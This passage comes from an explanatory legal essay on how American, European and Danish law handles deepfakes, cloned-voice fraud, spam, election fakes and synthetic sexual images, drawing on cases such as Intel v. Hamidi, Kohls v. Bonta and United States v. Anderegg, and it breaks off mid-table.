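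The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, says the bill would protect "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists (Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026)). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz, who had himself introduced the Take It Down Act, blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass her deepfake bill in the full Senate (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)).

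Denmark's proposal grew out of a political agreement in June 2025 to amend its copyright law. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the current bill in October 2026. It would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent, and give performers extra protection against imitations of their performances. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that a central aim is to make platforms remove illegal imitations quickly. Satire, parody and political criticism would remain lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others (Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026)). Stampe accepts that satire will be hard to define and would leave disputes to the courts.

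| Law | Status | Who can use it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | In force since 1 July 2024 | Everyone; record companies can sue for their artists | Injunction, actual damages and the offender's profits |
| NO FAKES Act, United States | Approved in committee on 18 June 2026; blocked in the Senate on 30 September | Everyone | Removal by platforms; civil claims |
| Danish bill | Introduced on 8 October 2026; the minister hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year | Everyone, with extra protection for performers | Removal by platforms |

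The legal category matters for American bills because of Section 230's exception for intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state likeness rights fall within it. In 2007 one court ruled that only federal intellectual property rights count. In 2021 another let Karen Hepp, a television presenter, sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph without permission. *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) describes the bill as creating a federal intellectual property right in voice and likeness, which would avoid this dispute. Lawmakers may therefore have good reason to classify a likeness as property even if they care mainly about privacy or dignity.

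### What property leaves out

Under Tennessee's law, the insurance worker whose colleague posts a fake nude of her could sue him herself, without help from the friend who took the original photograph. But the law awards actual damages and the offender's profits, and he made no profit. A singer can show what a company would normally pay to use her voice, but the insurance worker has no comparable price for a nude picture of herself, which she would never have sold. She would have to pay a lawyer to bring the case, and a court would have to decide how much of her humiliation counts as damage.

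Property law also treats permission differently from sexual consent. A licence is permission to use something, often in return for money, and it can last for years. A young actor who licenses her likeness to a studio might later find it in a sex scene she never imagined. She could object that she never agreed to that scene, but the studio would point to the contract. To limit this risk, the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would require licences to describe the intended uses and would cap them at ten years for adults. Those rules would make licences fairer, but the outcome of the dispute would still depend on what she had signed.

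Denmark's bill depends less on commercial value. Stampe told B.T. that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She had taken the photograph herself, so she could probably have made an ordinary copyright complaint, but she was upset at seeing her body and face manipulated into something that was not her. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a politician whose likeness appeared in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. The Danish bill might help him, but a law against sexual images would not.

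All three laws apply mainly to copies that reach other people. Unlike England's new offence, they would probably not cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer.

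## Spam and cloned voices: nuisance, trespass or fraud

In the 1990s, American internet companies sued the senders of junk email for trespassing on their computers, long before legislators gave people property rights in their voices. Courts and legislators later treated junk email as advertising, an invasion of privacy, protected speech and a threat to security. Cloned voices on the telephone raise similar questions. Fraud has a narrow legal definition, and two of the best-known voice-cloning cases of 2024 did not meet it, although most people would call a faked voice a fraud.

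### What counts as spam

Spamhaus, an organisation whose lists of spam sources help email providers decide what to block, defines spam as "unsolicited bulk email". This is more precise than the everyday meaning, any unwanted email, which is too vague for a law or a filter. A message is unsolicited if the recipient has not given verifiable permission for it, and bulk if it is one of many with substantially the same content. Spam must be both, which excludes a job enquiry to a stranger and a newsletter to subscribers. The subject matter makes no difference, so a charity appeal can be spam as easily as an advertisement for pills.

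The main rival definition, "unsolicited commercial email", depends on content as well as consent. CAUCE, the Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial Email, says it chose this definition mostly out of "political necessity". Many of its members saw a strong case for treating political and religious spam the same way, but they thought Congress would act only against people who advertised at other people's expense.

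Some marketers wanted a still narrower definition. Robert Wientzen, president of the Direct Marketing Association, an American trade body, said that spam was only email that "misrepresents an offer or misrepresents the originator" or otherwise tries to confuse or defraud people (Beckham 2003, *Intel v. Hamidi*, a law review note). Under this definition, an honest advertisement sent to any number of strangers would not be spam.

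In *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003), Spamhaus accuses the association of redefining "spam" so that Congress would legalise what its members did. It compares asking marketers about spam law to asking drunk drivers about drink-driving law. Spamhaus predicts an act that would in effect tell businesses "You CAN spam, just don't use fake headers" (headers record an email's sender and route). It expects that millions of small businesses would then start spamming and that the email system would collapse within 14 to 18 months.

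The essay is a polemic, but the marketers had an argument. Wientzen, as Spamhaus quotes him, saw the issue as one of "freedom of commercial speech". A company that gives its real name and stops when asked seems to do no more than a shop that posts catalogues to strangers. The comparison is weak because the shop pays for printing and postage, whereas CAUCE points out that an email costs its recipient more than its sender. An honest advertisement takes up as much room on a mail server as a dishonest one. The association's definition covered deception, which is a real wrong, but left out the burden that had made people complain.

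Marketers also disagreed with each other. MediaPost's *Industry Group Splits With Madison Avenue Over Meaning Of Spam* reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau worked with the association on joint guidelines for nine months, then withdrew when the association dropped the definition of spam. The bureau defined spam as commercial email sent without prior informed consent or an existing business relationship. Michael Mayor, who chaired the bureau's email committee, argued that if marketers refused to define spam, legislators would do it for them, and that California's legislators had already got it wrong.

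| Message | Unsolicited bulk email | Unsolicited commercial email | Deceptive email only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest advertisement to a million strangers | Spam | Spam | Not spam |
| A sales pitch written for one stranger | Not spam | Spam | Not spam |
| A political appeal to a million strangers | Spam | Not spam | Not spam |
| A pill advertisement to a million strangers under a false name | Spam | Spam | Spam |

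### Trespass on a mail server

The first plaintiffs to win avoided the question of definition. Cyber Promotions sent advertisements to hundreds of thousands of people, many of them subscribers to CompuServe, an early online service. When CompuServe told the company to stop and tried to filter its messages, Cyber Promotions sent more and disguised where they came from. CompuServe then sued for trespass to chattels, an old and little-used claim for interfering with someone's movable property.

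Unlike a landowner, the owner of a chattel must show harm to sue for trespass. In *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (Graham, 1997), Cyber Promotions argued that it had neither taken nor broken CompuServe's computers. Graham, a federal judge in Ohio, replied that the computers were valuable only because they served subscribers. Mass mailings used up disk space and processing power that subscribers could otherwise have used. False return addresses added to the load because the computers had to store undeliverable messages and try to return them to addresses that did not exist.

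Graham also counted the damage to CompuServe's reputation. Subscribers paid for their time online, including the time they spent opening and deleting advertisements. CompuServe received about 9,970 complaints about junk email in November 1996, and some customers left. CompuServe tacitly invited anyone on the internet to email its subscribers, but it had told Cyber Promotions that the invitation no longer applied. Graham granted a preliminary injunction, which barred Cyber Promotions from sending subscribers more unsolicited advertisements while the case continued.

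This reasoning gave the legal claim to the owner of the machines. Subscribers who had to delete the advertisements had no comparable claim, but their complaints mattered as evidence of harm to CompuServe.

Other companies followed with similar suits, and some added claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that prosecutors later used against Lori Drew. Internet Law Treatise's *Marketing* describes a 2001 case over 135 million emails in which the court held that an email's sender "accesses" every computer the message passes through. Trespass claims also spread beyond email. The auction site eBay used one to stop a rival's software from visiting its pages about 100,000 times a day to collect prices, although the visits had not yet slowed its servers, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

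The Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) limited this expansion. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails over 21 months to thousands of Intel employees, criticising the company's treatment of staff. He took people off his list if they asked. Intel told him to stop and tried to block his emails, but he got round the blocks by using different computers. Lower courts ordered him to stop, but the state's highest court reversed them by four votes to three.

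The majority found no evidence that the emails had damaged or slowed Intel's computers. Intel had lost working time because employees read and discussed what Hamidi wrote, but the court held that this no more injured a computer than an upsetting letter injures a mailbox. It distinguished CompuServe's case, in which the quantity of mail had burdened the machines. The judges also worried that if harmless contact were enough for trespass, as Intel argued, internet users might need advance permission from everyone they wrote to and from the owner of every server on the way.

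Beckham thought the court had overlooked real harm, because Hamidi's messages took up space on Intel's machines and Intel's technicians spent time trying to block them. He also pointed out that the mailings were bulk email even though they advertised nothing. They were spam by Spamhaus's definition but not by CAUCE's. The trespass claim did not depend on either definition, because the court considered only what the messages did to the computers. That test protected a critic of a large company, but it also meant that unwanted messages became a trespass only in large enough numbers.

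### Regulated advertising and the European privacy rule

By 2003 about three dozen American states had spam laws, and senders had no way to tell from an email address which state's law applied. California's law, the strictest, would have banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had consented or already did business with the sender. Congress replaced most of these laws before California's could take effect.

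The US Congress' *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* begins with findings that unsolicited commercial email had grown from about 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half, and that most of it was deceptive in some way. Yet the act does not ban unsolicited email. It applies to any message whose primary purpose is to advertise a product or service, even if the sender writes to only one person. The sender must:

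- use accurate headers and a subject line that doesn't mislead;
- identify the message as an advertisement and give a postal address;
- include a working way to opt out, and stop within ten business days of a request.

Under the CAN-SPAM Act, an honest advertiser may email a million strangers and need only stop writing to those who object, an outcome Spamhaus had predicted fairly accurately. The harm category also determined who could enforce the law. The FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and internet providers can do so, but ordinary recipients cannot sue, although some state laws had let them. States may still ban false or deceptive email, and parts of California's law have survived on that basis.

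European legislators treated spam as a threat to the recipient's privacy. Under a 2002 European Union directive, marketers generally need consent before they send the first message. The reasoning, as Oriola explains in *Regulating Unsolicited Commercial Electronic Mail*, is that an email address is personal data, and spammers usually collect and use it without the owner's agreement. Britain's version of the rule, in force since December 2003, makes an exception for a company's existing customers.

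This opt-in rule treats a recipient's silence as refusal, while the American opt-out rule treats it as consent to at least one message from every advertiser in the country. Both laws were aimed at marketing, so neither dealt with purely political mailings. Oriola thinks a total ban would have raised constitutional problems on both sides of the Atlantic.

### Anonymous speech

Virginia made it a crime to falsify the routing information of unsolicited bulk email, whatever the message was about. On three days in July 2003, Jeremy Jaynes sent more than 55,000 emails under false domain names to subscribers of the internet provider AOL, advertising a penny-stock picker and similar products. Police found discs in his home containing AOL account information that a former employee had stolen. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

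The Virginia Supreme Court at first upheld the conviction, then reheard the case and reversed itself in September 2008. Justice Agee (2008), in *Jeremy Jaynes v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, rejected the state's argument that the law merely prohibited a kind of trespass, because a person who used a false address would have been guilty even if AOL had given permission. Also, the earlier trespass cases were disputes between private companies, whereas here the government was punishing someone.

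Agee then explained that every email must carry a numerical address and a domain name, and that anyone can search public records to see who registered them. According to the evidence in the case, a sender could stay truly anonymous only by entering false information. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, especially about politics and religion. Anonymously emailing the *Federalist Papers*, which argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius", would have broken Virginia's law. The court struck the law down as overbroad because it was not limited to commercial or fraudulent messages. Jaynes was cleared of these charges, although nobody thought his own advertisements deserved protection. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2009, according to ACLU of Virginia's *Commonwealth v. Jaynes (amicus)*.

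The decision complicates Spamhaus's claim that legislators run into free-speech problems because they regulate content instead of consent. Virginia's definition ignored content, and the court objected to that. But the offence was falsifying an email's routing information, and the court's reasoning depended on the need for anonymity. The court did not decide whether a state could ban unsolicited bulk email from senders who give their real names.

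The First Amendment does not restrict private companies in this way. In 1996 a federal court ruled that Cyber Promotions had no First Amendment right to send advertisements to AOL's subscribers, because AOL was not the government. An email provider can therefore use the bulk definition of spam that Virginia could not, and block political mailings as well as advertisements for pills.

### Spam as a security problem

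All these categories depend on the sender being the person responsible for the message, which was often untrue by the mid-2000s. Matwyshyn (2006), in *Penetrating the Zombie Collective*, cites estimates that up to 80% of spam came from "zombies", home computers that someone else controlled without the owner's knowledge. Spammers and virus writers had begun to work together. Some messages installed harmful software. In others, senders posed as a bank and asked for the recipient's card details, a practice called phishing.

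Matwyshyn argues that American lawyers kept treating spam as annoying speech, like junk mail, after it had become mainly a means of committing crime. She points out that spam, unlike ordinary letters, can carry viruses. Treating spam as a security problem makes the owner of an infected computer a victim who also needs to act, for example by installing an update. It also calls for international cooperation, since the spammer, the infected machine and the recipient may be in three countries. FTC investigators once had to trace a message through 21 switches to find its sender.

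Her proposed security response would do little about the complaint that started the dispute, because an unwanted but honest advertisement is not a security threat. She doesn't dwell on this drawback. Her description of the trend is persuasive, but many of her figures are estimates from security companies, which had an interest in presenting the danger as large.

### Whether law or filters reduced spam

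The melt-down that Spamhaus predicted did not happen. The Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) reports that people were using email more than before. One filtering company classed 67% of the email it handled in the first eight months of 2005 as spam, down nine percent from a year earlier. AOL said its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003.

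The commission credits the improvement in people's inboxes mainly to better filters. Some providers told it that they rejected more than 80% of incoming email at the point of connection, because it came from known spam sources, and filtered the rest. Others limited how many messages each customer could send. One of them reported that this limit, along with tighter control of the channel that infected machines used, had almost eliminated the spam those machines sent from its network in 2004.

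The act had a clearer effect on companies that wanted to obey the law. When the commission's staff tested 100 leading online shops, 89% honoured requests to opt out. However, the commission was judging a law that it enforced itself, and compliance among well-known shops is weak evidence of how criminals behave. A year later, Matwyshyn cited reports that as many as 95% of spammers ignored the act or made only superficial changes. She also judged technical measures largely ineffective, which seems to contradict the commission. This is partly because a filter can protect an inbox without reducing the amount of spam people send.

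Later research found some evidence of deterrence. A study described on the London School of Economics' blogs (LSE, 2015) used 5.5 million spam messages that Americans received between 1998 and 2013. Neither the start of the act in January 2004 nor the new rules of 2008 had an obvious effect on volume. But when the researchers counted prosecutions, fines and detentions month by month, the results suggested that enforcement did deter spammers. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because enforcement and spam volumes can both change for other reasons, such as a new kind of filter. The results fit the view that passing a law achieved little until it was enforced.

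### What fraud requires

The marketers wanted spam to mean deceptive email, and Virginia's lawyers used "false" and "fraudulent" interchangeably. Agee corrected them, defining fraud as an intentional false statement of an important fact that leads someone to rely on it and suffer damage. A dissident who emails under a false name deceives people about who is writing, but this isn't fraud unless someone acts on the name and suffers a loss by doing so.

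This definition applies to civil claims, but criminal law can apply earlier. The federal crime of wire fraud covers a scheme to get money or property by deception over the telephone or the internet, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was deceived.

A cloned voice is false in the same sense that Jaynes's domain names were. It need not deceive anyone. A man who has lost his voice to illness may use a clone of it to talk to his family, who know it is a clone.

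A call about a fake family emergency is close to the standard case of fraud. In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded a million dollars, then $50,000. DeStefano soon learned that her daughter was safe. She later told a US Senate subcommittee that the police had treated the call as a prank because nobody had kidnapped the girl and she had paid nothing.

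If she had paid, the call would have met all three elements of fraud. Because she didn't, a civil fraud claim would have failed for lack of a loss, even though the call terrified her. "Prank" was still a poor description, because a caller who invents a kidnapping to get money has attempted a serious crime even if nobody pays. The greater obstacle in such cases is finding the caller. Nobody established that software had made the voice, and a frightened parent on a bad line may mistake a stranger's crying for her own child's.

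Americans told the FTC that they lost $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including $2.95 billion to impostors. The impostor figure includes losses to people who posed as banks, officials and technicians as well as relatives, and it doesn't show how many of them used a cloned voice. Many victims would not know whether the voice they heard was cloned. Others never report their losses, so the true total is probably higher.

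Calling the incident fraud does not guarantee that the victim gets the money back. American law generally makes a bank refund a transfer that a thief made from a customer's account. It gives much less protection to a grandmother who sends the money herself because she believes her grandson is in jail. Since October 2024, British banks must usually reimburse customers whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule applies whether or not the criminal is caught or the voice was real, but it doesn't cover cash, gift cards or payments abroad.

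### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote" for the November election, falsely implying that they could not vote in both. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording. The calls appeared to come from the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

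The message was deceptive, and a voter who believed it might have stayed home. But ordinary fraud law did not fit, because a lost vote is not a loss of money or property, so officials and campaigners turned to other categories.

| Who acted | Category | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire's attorney general | Voter suppression; impersonating a candidate | A jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025 |
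| Federal Communications Commission (FCC), against Kramer | Displaying a false caller number with intent to cause harm | $6 million fine in September 2024 |
| FCC, against Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | Failing to check the caller's right to use the number | $1 million settlement in August 2024 |
| The League of Women Voters and individual voters | Voter intimidation; unlawful robocalls | A federal civil lawsuit, filed in March 2024 |

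Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden had not entered the New Hampshire race and the recording never gave a name. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody knows which argument persuaded them.

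The acquittal and the fine are consistent. Prosecutors had to prove election offences to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The FCC, which regulates telephone companies, decided the matter itself and fined Kramer for the false telephone number under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. It did not have to show that the primary counted or that Biden was a candidate. If Kramer had played the same recording from his own number, the FCC would have needed a different rule to fine him.

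### Telephone and impersonation rules

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them, with some exceptions. In February 2024, within three weeks of the New Hampshire robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the act. The restriction therefore covered them without new legislation.

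Like Spamhaus's definition of spam, this category depends largely on consent. A robocall in a cloned voice can be illegal even if every word is true and nobody loses anything. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The CAN-SPAM Act gives recipients of spam no such right. The rule suits recorded calls better than live ones in which a swindler uses voice-changing software, because it is less clear that such a voice is "artificial" in the sense Congress meant.

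Since April 2025, callers have had to honor, within ten business days, any withdrawal of consent made in a reasonable way. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 act when they decide private lawsuits. The commission's ruling that a cloned voice is artificial therefore no longer binds those courts, though a judge can still agree with it, and the ordinary meaning of "artificial" supports it.

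Since April 2024, the FTC's impersonation rule has let it seek refunds and penalties from people who falsely pose as a business or a government body. The rule covers a caller who pretends to be a police officer collecting bail, but not one who pretends to be the jailed grandson, because the grandson is a private individual. In February 2024 the commission proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. Without the extension, it can still act against deceptive business practices, but getting money back for victims is harder than under the rule.

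### The fake recording of a school principal

In the same month as the New Hampshire calls, a recording spread through Pikesville, a suburb of Baltimore. It seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of the local high school, making racist and antisemitic remarks about pupils and staff. Strangers threatened him, and police guarded his home. In April 2024 police arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, and said he had made the recording with AI. Eiswert had been looking into Darien's use of school money, and the police believed the recording was revenge.

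The recording deceived the parents, colleagues and strangers online who relied on it, but the person it harmed was Eiswert, who never believed it. Darien also did not use it to obtain money or property. The wrong looks much more like defamation than fraud. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and American law leaves it mostly to private lawsuits.

| Who acted | Category | Outcome |
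|---|---|---|
| The school system, before anyone had shown that the recording was fake | Racist misconduct by a member of staff | Eiswert went on leave during an investigation and later moved to another school |
| Police and prosecutors | Disrupting school activities, retaliating against a witness, stalking; theft, over a separate payment | In April 2025 Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting the school and received four months in jail |
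| Eiswert | A civil claim over how the school system had treated him | A lawsuit against the school system |

Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The conviction was for an offence concerning the school's operations, which, like the hacking charge against Lori Drew, did not cover most of what had happened to the victim. Unlike that charge, it described something that had plainly taken place, since the recording had brought the school many angry calls and extra security.

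The school system first placed the incident in a familiar category, staff misconduct. Officials who hear a recording of a racist outburst have good reason to investigate the speaker, and the forgery worked because misconduct was the obvious category. It took the police about three months to announce that the principal was the victim.

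## Protected speech: the category that limits the others

A person accused of making a harmful fake can answer almost any of the charges described so far by arguing that the fake was protected speech. A judge who accepts this defence can dismiss the prosecution or strike down the whole statute, as judges did with Albany County's cyberbullying law and Virginia's law on falsified email.

Most of the remaining remedies depend on private parties. A candidate who appears in a fake video can publish a rebuttal, a platform can attach a label, and a person whose reputation suffers can sue for defamation. A rebuttal or a label leaves the video online, and a lawsuit over an election video will usually end long after the election.

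Speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The government may punish lies that do particular kinds of harm, such as fraud and perjury, but it has no general power to punish lying. A law that forbids deepfakes because they are false is therefore vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

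### Fitting a new misuse into an exception

Lawmakers can usually avoid strict scrutiny by limiting a law to expression that the First Amendment does not protect. Five categories of such expression matter most for AI misuse.

| Exception | What a prosecutor or plaintiff must show | A misuse that fits | A misuse that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Deception aimed at money or property; in a civil case, also reliance and loss | A cloned voice that asks a grandmother for bail money | The fake Biden robocall |
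| True threats | A serious statement that the speaker will commit unlawful violence, made with at least conscious disregard of how others will take it | A voice message in a cloned voice that promises to shoot a teacher | A grotesque fantasy of a politician's death that nobody would take for a plan |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and fault; public figures must show that the speaker knew it was false or ignored serious doubts | The fake recording of the Pikesville principal | A parody that nobody takes for fact |
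| Obscenity | Appeal to a prurient interest, patently offensive sexual conduct and no serious value | A highly explicit sexual deepfake | A fake nude that shows no sexual conduct |
| CSAM | A sexually explicit image of a real child, obscene or not | A fake made from a real pupil's photograph, according to several appeals courts | A picture of an invented child |

The Supreme Court rarely adds to this list of exceptions, so prosecutors have reason to stretch the existing ones. *The Myth Revisited* (2026), an article by an Ohio appeals judge, describes state prosecutors who increasingly use obscenity statutes against people who share intimate images without consent. The charge can succeed only if the image itself is explicit enough. In the VanBuren case, Vermont's highest court preferred a privacy argument.

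Political deepfakes are harder to fit into the exceptions to speech protection. Most of those exceptions involve an injury to a particular person or a gain for the speaker, but a fake video of a candidate may cost nobody money and slightly mislead thousands of voters.

### California's ban on election deepfakes

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement that criticised Kamala Harris in a computer-generated copy of her voice. That September California enacted AB 2839, a law against "materially deceptive" election media. It covered digitally made or altered images and recordings that a reasonable person would mistake for authentic and that were likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Anyone who received such material could sue.

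Kohls and other satirists challenged the law. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked it provisionally in October 2024 and permanently in August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). He found that it restricted speech because of its content and favoured one viewpoint, since it banned fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. The law also gave candidates and broadcasters more freedom than other speakers.

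California argued that AB 2839 resembled existing rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez compared the elements and disagreed. Defamation law compensates people for damage to their reputation, but AB 2839 applied when harm was merely "reasonably likely", counted harm to a candidate's electoral prospects, and let almost anyone sue. It also did not require the reliance and injury that fraud does. California answered that voters are injured when a lie manipulates their votes, but under *Alvarez* an intent to deceive is not enough.

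The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but he thought narrower laws could serve it. California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with their voting. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who suffered actual harm. He also held that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

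Even the requirement to label parody failed. AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a disclaimer in letters as large as any others in the video, and in Kohls's case the disclaimer would have filled the screen. In his 2024 order, Mendez found that this requirement probably forced people to speak against their will. A state must justify ordering a speaker to add a label, a burden that doesn't apply to a platform adding its own labels.

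A companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez struck it down the same month. He relied on platforms' immunity under Section 230. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers, California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed briefs on the removal law in January and March 2026. The appeal still appears to be pending.

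### Why rebuttal may come too late

The best argument for laws restricting election deepfakes is that a deepfake acts as false evidence. Voters can discount an opponent's insult because they know who is speaking and why, but a recording seems to let them hear the candidate for themselves. A rebuttal works only if it reaches the same voters before they vote, and the candidate has almost no chance of that if a convincing fake appears the night before. A defamation suit may win the candidate money two years later, but it will not lead to a new election.

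Mendez accepted part of this argument. He cited evidence that political deepfakes can change how people vote or discourage them from voting, and he mentioned the New Hampshire robocalls. California's expert called the fakes "sticky" and said they spread too fast for governments to counteract. The satirists' expert replied that fact-checking tools already work at scale, and named X's chatbot, Grok, and Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. Mendez ruled against the state because it had not met its burden of proving that such alternatives would fail. He did not need to find that corrections reach most of the people who see a fake.

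The robocalls are also weaker support for AB 2839 than they seem. They misled people about the effect of voting in a primary, so one of Mendez's narrower laws could have covered them. The hard case for his approach is a realistic fake video, released the evening before an election, in which a candidate confesses to taking a bribe. Those laws wouldn't cover it because it isn't about voting procedures, and the candidate could only sue for defamation, which is slow.

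### Minnesota's law survives without a ruling on speech

Minnesota made election deepfakes a crime in 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes part of the law, which targets deepfakes meant to influence elections. The law applies to someone who spreads such a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person shown, and who knows or should know that it is fake.

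Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in February to block the law while their case continued, but did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for urgent relief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges thought the ban did not cover Kohls's video because its title included the word "parody", so he had not shown that the law threatened him and lacked standing to challenge it.

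His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the court to rehear the case. They argued that the statute's only test is how realistic a video is, with no exception for words that accompany it. The word "parody" was in the title of the post, not in the video, so a viewer who received a copy might never see it. Their objection is serious for satirists, who must now trust prosecutors to read the law as the judges did.

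X sued over the same law and has also failed so far. In December 2025 a judge refused to rule in its favour because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). According to FindLaw, users who spread deepfakes might face charges, but the judge thought X itself was unlikely to break the law.

Minnesota could thus still enforce its ban after the February ruling, while courts had blocked California's. The different outcomes are weak evidence of which law is better drafted, because no appeals court had decided the speech question in either case. Prosecutors may have more success with sexual deepfakes. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a ban on AI-generated intimate images would be much easier to defend than California's restriction on political speech.

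### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more openly in November 2026 than two years earlier. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reported for Nieman Lab that this spending was over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The multiple is so large partly because the comparison implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024.

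By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Michael Franz and Travis Ridout blame the patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure.

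These figures count uses of AI, whether or not they were deceptive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, which misleads nobody about a candidate, while others made deepfakes, such as an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The figures don't measure how many voters believed a fake, but they show that labels, the mildest of the usual remedies, were missing from most of the advertisements they might have helped voters judge.

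### Sexual images of children who do not exist

The Supreme Court removed CSAM, seemingly the category least open to a free-speech defence, from the First Amendment's protection because of what happens to the child in the picture. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court reasoned that each image records a child's abuse, that circulation adds to the harm, and that sales pay for more abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it extended the exclusion to possession at home, because a state may try to destroy the market.

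Congress then banned computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down that ban because images made without a real child recorded no crime and created no victim. The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images encouraged abuse and sustained the market for real CSAM, and that prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from artificial ones. The court found none of these reasons sufficient. It did not decide the status of images made by altering photographs of real children, which it considered closer to those in *Ferber*. The fake nudes at Lancaster Country Day School were of this kind.

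Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions of minors that expressly applies even if the minor does not exist. Relying on obscenity avoids the objection that the government is punishing protected speech, but it brings in a limit on obscenity law that does not apply to CSAM. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for keeping obscene material at home.

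That limit decided part of a case against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged him with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of invented children, and with distributing the images, sending them to a minor and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed (*United States v. Anderegg*, 25 August 2026).

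The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because it protects only obscene material about adults, and because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that *Stanley* depended on the privacy of the home, regardless of what the films showed, and that the films in that case had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government's remaining arguments repeated those the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. That ruling had left room for stronger evidence linking artificial images to abuse, but prosecutors offered none, and the judges looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

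| What the image shows | Sharing or selling it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| A real child | A crime, obscene or not | A crime |
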